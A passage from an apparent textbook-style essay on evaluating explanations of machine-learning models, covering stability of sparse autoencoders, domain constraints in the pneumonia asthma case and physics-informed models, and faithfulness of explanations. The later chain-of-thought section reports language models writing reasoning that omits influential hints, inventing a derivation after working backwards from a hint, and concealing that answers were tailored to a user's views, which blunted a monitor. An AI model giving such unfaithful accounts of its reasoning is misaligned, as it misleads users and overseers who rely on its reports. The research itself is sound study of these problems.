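Instability across training data is a different concern. The explanation may perfectly describe a model that would have been different if trained on other patients. Suppose the hospital's table has 1,000 patients. Of the 80 with asthma, 6 died, and of the other 920, 110 died. If we ignore age and blood pressure, the effect of asthma on the log-odds is ln(6/74) − ln(110/810) = −0.52, close to the weight in the formula. If 10 of the asthmatic patients had died instead of 6, the effect would have been +0.05.

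Statisticians usually check for this with the bootstrap. They draw 1,000 patients at random from the table, with repeats allowed, refit the model, and do this many times. With these numbers, the weight for asthma would be positive in roughly one refit out of twelve. The hospital would need records from more patients with asthma to make the sign more stable. A better explanation method would not help, since everyone can already read the weight.

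### The same data with a different seed

Changing the random seed doesn't change the pneumonia formula, because it has a single best fit. Neural networks have many good solutions, and the one that training finds can depend on the random starting point. This is also true of the networks that researchers train to explain other networks, of which sparse autoencoders are the best-studied example. Their training starts from random patterns set by the seed and adjusts them until a few at a time can rebuild each activation.

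Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They paired each pattern in one autoencoder with a pattern in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a pattern as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the pattern and for the weights that write it back.

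By this standard, two autoencoders for a language model with 160 million parameters shared 42% of their patterns. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 patterns, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the patterns in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared patterns made sense. One autoencoder had a pattern for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted when it was active with about 87% accuracy. The pattern matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. So if a researcher searches one autoencoder for signs of lying and finds none, the language model may still represent lying in a way that an autoencoder trained from another seed would have revealed.

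Overlap depends heavily on the design. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of keeping a fixed number of patterns, was more stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritise consistency, and report an average similarity of 0.80 for language-model activations with suitable design choices. Because this score is an average, it is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%. For example, it would also be 0.80 if three-quarters of the patterns had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35.

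The most detailed study of the problem makes it look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 patterns each on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a pattern reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most patterns came back either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never came back were active less often, and their labels more often described spelling or punctuation. Removing a group of them harmed the autoencoder's reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing a group of stable patterns a quarter of the size.

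Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable patterns from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. The individual patterns therefore seem to be a partly arbitrary way of describing a region that is not itself arbitrary. The researchers built more stable autoencoders by pooling patterns from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. These autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as normal ones.

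### Do the random baselines undermine these tools?

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported that partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, but some details of their experiment weaken the case that the patterns are mostly products of the seed. The version that kept up on every test was only loosely tied to its random start, since each pattern could turn by up to about 37 degrees. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. The versions with completely fixed random parts explained only 58% and 60%. With fixed random patterns, the score for editing the model's behaviour was also lower, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

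On a similar autoencoder, Chanin estimated that scores from two single runs of the test for identifying concepts with one pattern must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable. The random and trained versions differed by 0.03 on that test. Repeated runs might show that this difference is real, but a benchmark this noisy is poorly suited to detecting it.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that training often leaves the patterns close to where they started, which would help explain why results differ between seeds. They have not confirmed this, and it can't account for every pattern. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so two autoencoders with fixed random patterns would share almost none. A pattern that reappears in 95% of GPT-2 runs must therefore reflect something in the activations. Reappearance across seeds may be a better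 test than the standard benchmarks, because a random dictionary would fail it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Stable but worthless explanations

If a hospital told every patient "your age mattered most", the explanation would be perfectly stable but useless, and often false. Its L would be zero, it would involve no sampling, and no retraining could change it. Chanin likewise notes that an arbitrary benchmark score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

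Less obvious versions of this problem occur in practice. SmoothGrad, a popular method, adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages their gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on L for this method and for a variant of LIME. The limit is higher for steeper models, and doubling the spread of the noise halves it.

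In the model that takes the worse of two symptoms, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the two explanations from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). The ratio falls from 25 to about 1.1. The new explanations fairly describe the model's average behaviour over a wide range of patients. But the first patient's explanation now implies that a slight improvement in symptom *b* would lower the score, which is false.

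Stability is therefore only worth having in an explanation that passes some other test. Yu and Kumbier built this idea into a general framework for data analysis, which *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) sets out. It has three principles:

- Predictability is a check against reality. A model that predicts new observations badly is not a good source of conclusions.
- Computability means that people can carry out the analysis with the computing power they have. Later versions of the framework also include realistic simulations.
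- Stability means that a result stays acceptably consistent under appropriate changes to the data or the model.

A change is "appropriate" if the analyst can justify it from knowledge of the subject and of how the data were produced. The changes include human decisions that ordinary error bars leave out, such as how to phrase the question, which records to collect and how to clean them. Analysts also have to document these decisions and the reasons for them.

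Data cleaning can matter as much as the choice of patients. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, describe a class of graduate students who cleaned the same hospital data on children's head injuries. A clinician guided them, but they handled missing and inconsistent entries in very different ways. The resulting differences in predictive performance were comparable to those from bootstrapping each student's table. The comparison covered only predictions, but explanations of the models would depend on the same cleaning choices.

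To apply the framework to the asthma weight, the hospital could prepare one table that treats a blank entry as "no asthma" and another that leaves those patients out. It would draw bootstrap samples from both tables, fit several types of model to each sample, and discard the models that predict poorly. The remaining models would be a small sample of the Rashomon set. If nearly all of them gave asthma a negative effect, the hospital could be fairly confident that the pattern was in its records and did not depend on one analyst's choices. This would not rule out an error common to all the records.

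## Plausibility: agreement with knowledge of the domain

The asthma weight in the pneumonia formula is readable, traceable and fairly stable, but a doctor may still object to its minus sign. This objection is about plausibility, meaning whether the formula agrees with domain knowledge.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, imagine a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could apply this rule, but it doesn't fit what people know about weather. The quality it lacks is justifiability, a term that they take from Martens and Baesens. By their definition, one model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge. (They use "plausibility" only for how convincing a model is.)

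### Constraints and how to count them

A constraint is hard if a model has to satisfy it and soft if the model should preferably satisfy it. No probability can exceed 1, so that limit is hard. The expectation that risk rises with age might be soft, because a small dip at some age is conceivable. Four types of constraint are common:

| Type | Pneumonia example | River example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: an effect has a known direction | Asthma does not lower the risk | Warmer air with the same rain lowers the flow |
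| Monotonicity: the output never falls as an input rises | Risk never falls with age | Wetter ground never yields less water from the same storm |
| Range: a value stays within possible limits | Risk lies between 0 and 1 | Soil never holds more water than it has room for |
| Conservation: what goes in must come out or stay inside | – | Rain minus evaporation and outflow equals the change in stored water |

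The river examples follow *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 37 tests for models that predict river flow from the weather. Some of the tested models failed in obvious ways. One put 363 mm of water in a soil layer with room for 320 mm.

The pneumonia formula violates one of the three constraints in its column. The version with +0.5 for asthma violates none, so it is more justifiable. But the number of violations depends on who writes the list, and counting them gives a harmless violation the same weight as a dangerous one. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposed a weighted measure and applied it to credit scoring.

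Constraints can also be too easy to satisfy. A model that gives every patient a risk of 11.6% satisfies every constraint in the pneumonia column, since its output never falls with age and asthma never lowers it. HydroTuring avoids this problem by setting minimum responses. For example, after a 60 mm storm, the wetter ground must yield at least 1.2 mm more water than the drier ground.

### The pneumonia study

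The asthma weight in the invented formula is based on a real case, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

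Another method in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled that this method produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma reached care sooner and received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients.

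The researchers were confident that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. So they decided to go ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression also had a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could see it and change it to zero or a positive number.

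About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and described each with 46 features. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model was a generalized additive model, like the one in the bicycle experiment, with extra terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

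Each fⱼ is a graph of risk against one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map of risk against two. Training fits the single-feature graphs first, then looks for pairs of features that reduce the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave a model with 56 terms. Repeating the training on 100 resampled sets of patients provided error bars for the graphs.

This model had the highest AUC in the comparison, at 0.857. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.846 and logistic regression scored 0.843. The differences are small, but this is another case where a readable model was at least as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data.

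The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing this by either deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term's graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not change their average risk score.

Several other graphs also looked wrong:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same explanation as for asthma, and wanted to investigate before editing the terms.
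- Risk barely changed between heart rates of 40 and 120. It turned out that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, apparently because staff entered normal values that way.
- Risk jumped slightly at age 67. The researchers suggested that retirement might have changed people's activity or health insurance, but did not settle the question.

Nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s, because the rule-learning method did not produce a rule about it. This supports the team's earlier worry that the networks contained other problems.

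Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the model's use. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would get better forecasts by keeping the asthma term. The same term is dangerous in a model that decides who gets the care. The study provides evidence that readability let people find and remove implausible patterns, but it does not report a trial of the repaired model, so it does not show whether patients did better afterwards.

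### Restricting the form of the model

Developers can also impose domain knowledge during training, for example by allowing only models that satisfy it. Suppose the imaginary hospital refits its formula, requiring the asthma weight w to be at least zero. The training error is lowest at w = −0.5 and keeps rising as w moves away from that value, so the best permitted value is zero.

The other parameters adjust slightly. If asthma is unrelated to age and blood pressure in the invented table of 1,000 patients, removing its effect lowers the constant from −3 to about −3.03. A 60-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma now has log-odds of −3.03 + 0.4 + 0.8 = −1.83. The predicted risk rises from 9.1% to 13.8%, and the hospital flags the patient.

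The new formula no longer contradicts the doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous, but it doesn't include that belief either. To include it, someone would have to choose a positive weight for asthma by hand. With a weight of +0.5 and the original constant, the formula would give this patient a risk of 21.4%, which would be based partly on the doctors' judgement.

The constrained formula also fits the old records less well. It predicts about nine deaths among the 80 patients with asthma, but only six died. A test set from the same hospital would probably show the same mismatch, so anyone judging by test accuracy alone would think the constraint was a mistake.

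Constraining one weight may also shift the pattern to another variable. If the records had a column for inhaler use, refitting the model while preventing a negative asthma weight could give inhaler use a negative weight instead. This is probably why Caruana warns that removing variables such as asthma from the data does not solve the problem, and recommends keeping them in and editing the trained model, which leaves the other terms unchanged.

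The constraint makes the weight more stable. Without it, about one bootstrap refit in twelve gave asthma a positive weight. With it, the other eleven would all give a weight of exactly zero, but this agreement comes from the constraint and is not evidence about asthma.

Other kinds of knowledge need other restrictions. A developer can write a weight as e^u, which is positive whatever value of u the training finds. A network for river flow can divide each day's water between outflow and storage in fractions that add up to 1, so that no water disappears. In chemistry, a network can predict the energy E of a group of atoms and calculate the force on each atom i as

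Fᵢ = −∇ᵢE

This means the force points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest. Forces calculated this way conserve energy in a simulation.

### Adding a penalty to the training error

The second way leaves the form of the model alone and adds a cost for violations:

total error = L_data + ν × L_phys

L_data is the usual prediction error, L_phys measures how badly the model violates the constraint, and ν sets the importance of the violation. For the asthma weight, L_phys could be w² when w is negative and zero otherwise. If the training error near its lowest point is roughly a parabola with curvature k, the best weight is

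w = −0.5 × k / (k + 2ν)

The weight is −0.25 with ν = k/2 and −0.05 with ν = 4.5k. A larger ν brings it closer to zero, but it does not reach zero at any finite ν.

Another weakness of penalties on neural networks is that developers calculate them only at particular inputs. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2021) point out in *SaDe* that this reduces violations on the training set without guaranteeing that predictions for new cases will obey the constraint. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) found that, in a climate model, networks trained with penalties for breaking conservation laws violated energy conservation less than a network trained without them, but more than a conventional physical scheme, which conserved energy perfectly.

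In this literature, a "hard constraint" usually means one built into the model, and a "soft constraint" means a penalty. The terms describe how a constraint is imposed, so a developer can impose even a law known to be true as a soft constraint. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends trying hard constraints first. It suggests penalties where the requirement is not strict, or where a hard constraint would be very difficult to build or would slow training too much.

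### Do constraints improve predictions on new data?

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos (2026), in *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning*. They predicted four properties of liquids and their vapours at different temperatures. The Clapeyron equation, an exact law of thermodynamics, connects all four:

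ΔH = (dp/dT) × T × (V_vapour − V_liquid)

ΔH is the heat needed to evaporate a fixed amount of the liquid, p the pressure of its vapour, T the temperature, and the two V's the volumes of that amount as vapour and as liquid. The hard-constrained network predicted p and the volumes and calculated ΔH from the equation. The soft-constrained networks predicted all four and were penalised during training when their predictions deviated from the equation. The data set contained 102,121 measurements of 879 molecules. The researchers tested the networks on the 20% of molecules they had left out of training.

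The hard-constrained and penalty-trained networks predicted vapour pressure and vapour volume about equally accurately. The hard-constrained network satisfied the equation with an average error of about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.0035 for the better penalty method. But three of its ten training runs produced large errors in ΔH. Early in training, the equation can give a negative value for ΔH, which the network replaces with a tiny positive number. Small changes to the parameters then have no effect on ΔH, so the error in ΔH provides no gradient for adjusting them. The penalty method was more reliable across seeds, and Pavšek and colleagues expect its small inconsistencies to be acceptable for most uses.

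Adjusting the penalty's strength ν automatically during training, instead of keeping it fixed, halved the violation of the equation and reduced the average number of passes through the data from 40 to 27.

Models of atoms show that some facts are easier to learn from data than others. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and neither does listing its atoms in a different order. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings would be enough to teach a network that rotation does not matter. The neighbours of an atom with 30 neighbours can be listed in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so almost every modern design has the irrelevance of order built in.

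The network had no built-in rotation rule but did as well as the best constrained models. It had an F1 score of 0.924 on a standard test of finding stable materials, compared with 0.925 for the leading constrained model, and the lowest energy errors on all seven sets of molecules. However, it needed more passes through the training data, and for the materials test the researchers averaged its predictions over rotated copies of each material, which reintroduces some knowledge of rotation.

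Some networks predict forces directly instead of calculating them from an energy, which makes them two to three times faster. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that these networks sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks but do not conserve energy in simulations of moving atoms. Bigi and colleagues found that such networks often do worse in practical calculations than energy-conserving models with equal or higher test errors. They recommend direct forces mainly for early training, or in combination with energy-conserving ones.

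Li and colleagues also found that a river model can score well while violating physics. They fitted two simple models to the same record of river flow. One conserved water, and the other lost 15% of it without accounting for the loss. On a common score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, the first got 0.97 and the second 0.93. Under a widely cited guideline, anything above 0.75 is very good.

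Building water conservation into a network fixed only its water balance. Five versions of such a network balanced water over the long term to within 0.001% of rainfall, but each failed two to six other tests. One version predicted 2.3 mm *less* water from a storm when the ground was wetter. Overall, models based on physical equations passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, compared with 74% for learned models.

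Constraints may be most useful when conditions change. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) found that models combining physical equations with learned parts outperformed both purely physical and purely data-driven ones.

These results suggest that a constraint is a good way to give a model the property it describes, but not a reliable way to improve accuracy. An ordinary test score may not reflect this benefit, because a model can violate a law and still predict well on familiar cases.

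### When the knowledge or the data are wrong

Domain knowledge can be mistaken, and a constraint based on a mistake could hide a discovery. If asthma protected people from pneumonia, a formula with w ≥ 0 could never show it. Clear documented cases of this are hard to find, perhaps partly because the finished model contains no trace of the pattern the constraint removed.

Bigi and colleagues describe a case in which making a model obey a true law of symmetry blocked a search. Software can look for a stable crystal by repeatedly moving the atoms in the direction of the forces on them. Titanium has a cubic structure that is unstable in calculations that leave out heat. In a model with exact symmetry, the forces in this structure cancel out, so the search stays there. The unconstrained model's small errors broke the symmetry, and the search moved on to a more stable structure. Physicists already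 knew that the cubic structure was unstable, so the constraint did not hide anything new.

A true constraint can also make predictions worse when the data are wrong. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, used two sets of rainfall records for 530 American river basins. The two sets gave different rainfall totals, so at least one was biased. A network forced to conserve water predicted river flow less well overall than one without the constraint, which had learned to compensate for errors in the rainfall data. This compensation explained only a small part of the advantage that neural networks had over conventional models.

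The pneumonia study may be the best example of what a constraint can hide. If the researchers had prevented the model from the start from treating asthma as lowering the risk, they would have avoided the dangerous prediction. But they might never have asked the doctors about it, or found signs that the treatment of asthmatic patients was working very well. The heart-rate graph similarly revealed something about how staff had filled in the records. A visible violation of domain knowledge is therefore worth investigating, because it may reflect a coding error, chance, a true pattern that is unsafe to use, or a real discovery.

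Developers can keep this benefit by first training the model without the constraint, then examining the violations before deciding what to impose. This finds surprises that contradict an expectation on the list, but it is less useful for finding surprises the list doesn't cover. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that checking whether a network has learned an expected concept is usually easy, while finding a new concept without any initial idea of it is usually very difficult.

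Checking a constraint also requires the model to output the quantities involved. Li and colleagues could run only 11 of their 37 tests on a flood-forecasting network, mostly because it predicts river flow but not evaporation or stored water, so nobody can check its water balance from its outputs.

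## Convincing explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is plausible in the second sense if it convinces its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from faithfulness to the model's reasoning. They complain that many researchers confuse the two and that most do not say which one they are measuring.

The pneumonia formula can illustrate all four combinations. Take the 70-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, whom the hospital flags:

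| Explanation | Convincing to a doctor? | Faithful to the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| "Low blood pressure raised the risk" | Yes | Yes, it added 0.8 to the log-odds |
| "Asthma raised the risk" | Yes | No, it subtracted 0.5 |
| "Asthma lowered the risk" | No | Yes |
| "The patient arrived on an odd-numbered day" | No | No, the formula has no input for the date |

A doctor who has the formula can see that the claim that asthma raises the risk is false. If the model were a neural network, the doctor would have only the explanation, and the false claim fits medical knowledge better than the true one.

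Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model used. By the same reasoning, the improved scores in the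 sleep study show that transparent assistance was useful, but not that it described the software accurately.

### What people find convincing

Machine-learning researchers often assume that people prefer short explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with if-then rules that software had learned from data. Two such rules, both for recognising poisonous mushrooms, look very different but fit the data almost equally well. The first requires only a foul odour, and all 2,160 mushrooms it covers are poisonous. The second requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and all 2,192 mushrooms it covers are poisonous.

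In five experiments, 390 people recruited online made 2,958 judgments. The experiment on length used 158 pairs of rules, each pairing a short rule with a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers chose topics that participants would understand but could not judge reliably without looking things up. They calculated a rank correlation between length and preference, in which a positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

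The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities. It was not significantly different from zero for traffic accidents (0.05) or films (−0.01). Participants therefore preferred longer rules on two of the four topics and did not prefer shorter rules on any of them.

The researchers ran further experiments to find out why people preferred longer rules. One possibility was that people misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually invites both groups, whereas a rule with "and" applies only to cases that meet every condition. When the researchers excluded people who misread the word, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

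When participants saw how many films each rule covered and how many it got right, they also tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (0.24), but the number of films behind it made no significant difference. For example, one rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another made the same prediction for English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, chance alone could easily shift the percentage by six or seven points, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the second rule is more accurate.

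A rule was also more convincing if it contained conditions that seemed relevant, and one could be enough. In earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people trusted rules more when the conditions were related to each other. They found a rule that linked a city's quality of life to being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers more acceptable than one that combined the cultural title with the number of airlines founded there.

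None of these effects depends on whether an explanation is faithful. The participants knew nothing about how any model worked, so an extra condition, a precise percentage or a relevant-sounding detail could add as much plausibility to a false explanation as to a faithful one.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models produce detailed, relevant and coherent text, so their explanations are likely to be convincing whether or not they are true. The reasoning that many models write before answering, called a chain of thought, often improves the answer and reads like a person's working.

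Researchers often treat a language model's written chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that 217 of the papers relied on the written reasoning for safety or as a description of the model's internal process. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35.

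When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it gave a convincing description of the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the lookup table.

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint. *CRoS*, an October 2026 paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses the following version:

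1. Choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. With open-ended questions, it is unlikely to land on that answer by guessing.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

If 200 answers switched and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 50 of them, the score would be 25%. In *CRoS*, another language model decides whether the reasoning contains an acknowledgement.

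The approach comes from a 2023 study in which Turpin and others rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

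In 2025, Chen and others tested models trained for long reasoning. They put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are higher than in the earlier study, but most explanations still left out something that had influenced the answer.

#### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text cannot describe every calculation in a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly argued that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness.

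Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models. At least 80% of the texts failed to mention the hint in every combination of model, data set and type of hint. They then generated many answers to each question, because if the hint is missing only because the text is short, some of the answers should mention it. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or marked with black squares, further attempts made little difference.

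This is good evidence that some omissions are due to chance or brevity, at least for hints that look like advice. Some of the explanations also passed other tests of faithfulness, such as whether the answer changes when researchers delete the reasoning. But a user normally reads one explanation, not sixteen, and omitting a hint is serious if that hint determined the answer.

Some explanations also contain invented steps, which can't be attributed to keeping the explanation short. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this would lead to 4.

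#### Measurements from 2026

More recent work shows that the result depends on how the hint reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with published weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also received information about the user's political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

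The test was stricter than the earlier ones because the reasoning had to state the decision to adapt the answer to the user's views, not just mention those views. For all 15 models, the reasoning stated this decision 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message. It also stated the decision less often for raw material than for a summary. Telling the models to name their sources reduced the difference between tools and messages in seven models but increased it in four.

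Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, although the researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the information. The exact rates also depend on which language model judged the texts. A second judge found more statements of the decision, but the pattern was the same.

Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect which answers had been adapted to the user. Adding the written reasoning to the conversation and answer raised its AUC by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the information was in the user's message, and brought no clear improvement when the information came from a tool. For this task, a convincing account of the reasoning was of little help to a monitor that could already see the answer.

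Even when the reasoning includes the decisive step, readers may not recognise it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small language models after each step of a mathematics problem and let them finish 50 times from that point. They counted a step as important if it changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, the step "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect. A very similar later step, which questioned the coordinates of a point, raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

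Language models that read the solutions were better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but they fell far short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Special training helped them mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. A reader may therefore follow every step of a correct solution and still not know which steps produced the answer.

### Do the two qualities improve together?

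If developers could make explanations more faithful by making them more convincing, the distinction would matter less in practice. Explanation-guided training is a direct attempt at something similar. People mark the evidence that a model should use, and the developers add a penalty when its explanation points elsewhere:

total error = L_pred + λ × L_exp

This has the same form as the penalties for violating physical laws, with L_pred as the prediction error and λ as the weight, but L_exp measures how far the explanation is from the human markings.

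Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the method on pictures of clothes in front of photographic backgrounds. They gave the networks a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut gave no information. Some training methods changed the heat maps by penalising highlights outside the garment or matching the map to its outline. Others changed the training pictures, for example by showing the garment alone.

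Training the network to produce convincing heat maps increased the share of highlighting inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the pictures improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the garment, but it usually improved the heat maps less.

Faithfulness did not reliably rise with either plausibility or robustness to the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by covering parts of the picture, starting with those the heat map ranked most important, and checking how soon the prediction changed. In one setting, showing the network only the garment made it more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods became less faithful.

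The coloured square case helps explain this. Combining all the training methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, and its heat maps highlighted the garment more. Yet the heat maps became less faithful, probably because the highlighting shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did. The original heat maps could be more faithful because they showed the square that the network was using. The experiment used artificial shortcuts, and other faithfulness tests might give different results, but it is good evidence that agreement with human markings does not prove a model uses the right features.

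In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) found a more direct trade-off in written explanations. They trained a small language model to explain the predictions of classifiers that combine pictures and text. One version learned only to imitate human-like explanations. The CAuSE version also learned to match the classifier's predictions, including when the researchers swapped some of the classifier's internal values between two inputs.

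Across four classifiers and three data sets, CAuSE had a higher combined faithfulness score in all 12 comparisons. Its wording overlapped less with the reference explanations in 11 of them and equally in the other. The drop in overlap was sometimes large. In one comparison, overlap fell from 0.55 to 0.13, while the faithfulness score rose only from 41.5 to 44.9.

Both measurements are indirect. An explanation can be convincing without using the same words as a reference text, and the faithfulness score compares predicted answers, not the reasons given after "because". For instance, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm. The imitation's explanation was "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", and CAuSE's was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call CAuSE's explanation faithful because it includes the classifier's answer, but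 this does not establish that the classifier used the lack of colour.

Faithfulness and plausibility do not always conflict. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) studied a neural network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns medical codes. They trained simple linear formulas to reproduce the network's outputs and used the formulas as explanations. The formulas' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. A classifier that stood in for a clinician rated 65 of 99 explanations from the formulas as informative, compared with 48 from the network. But similar outputs are only partial evidence of faithfulness, because the models in a Rashomon set can agree on most cases for different reasons.

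### Is a faithful explanation of any use if nobody finds it convincing?

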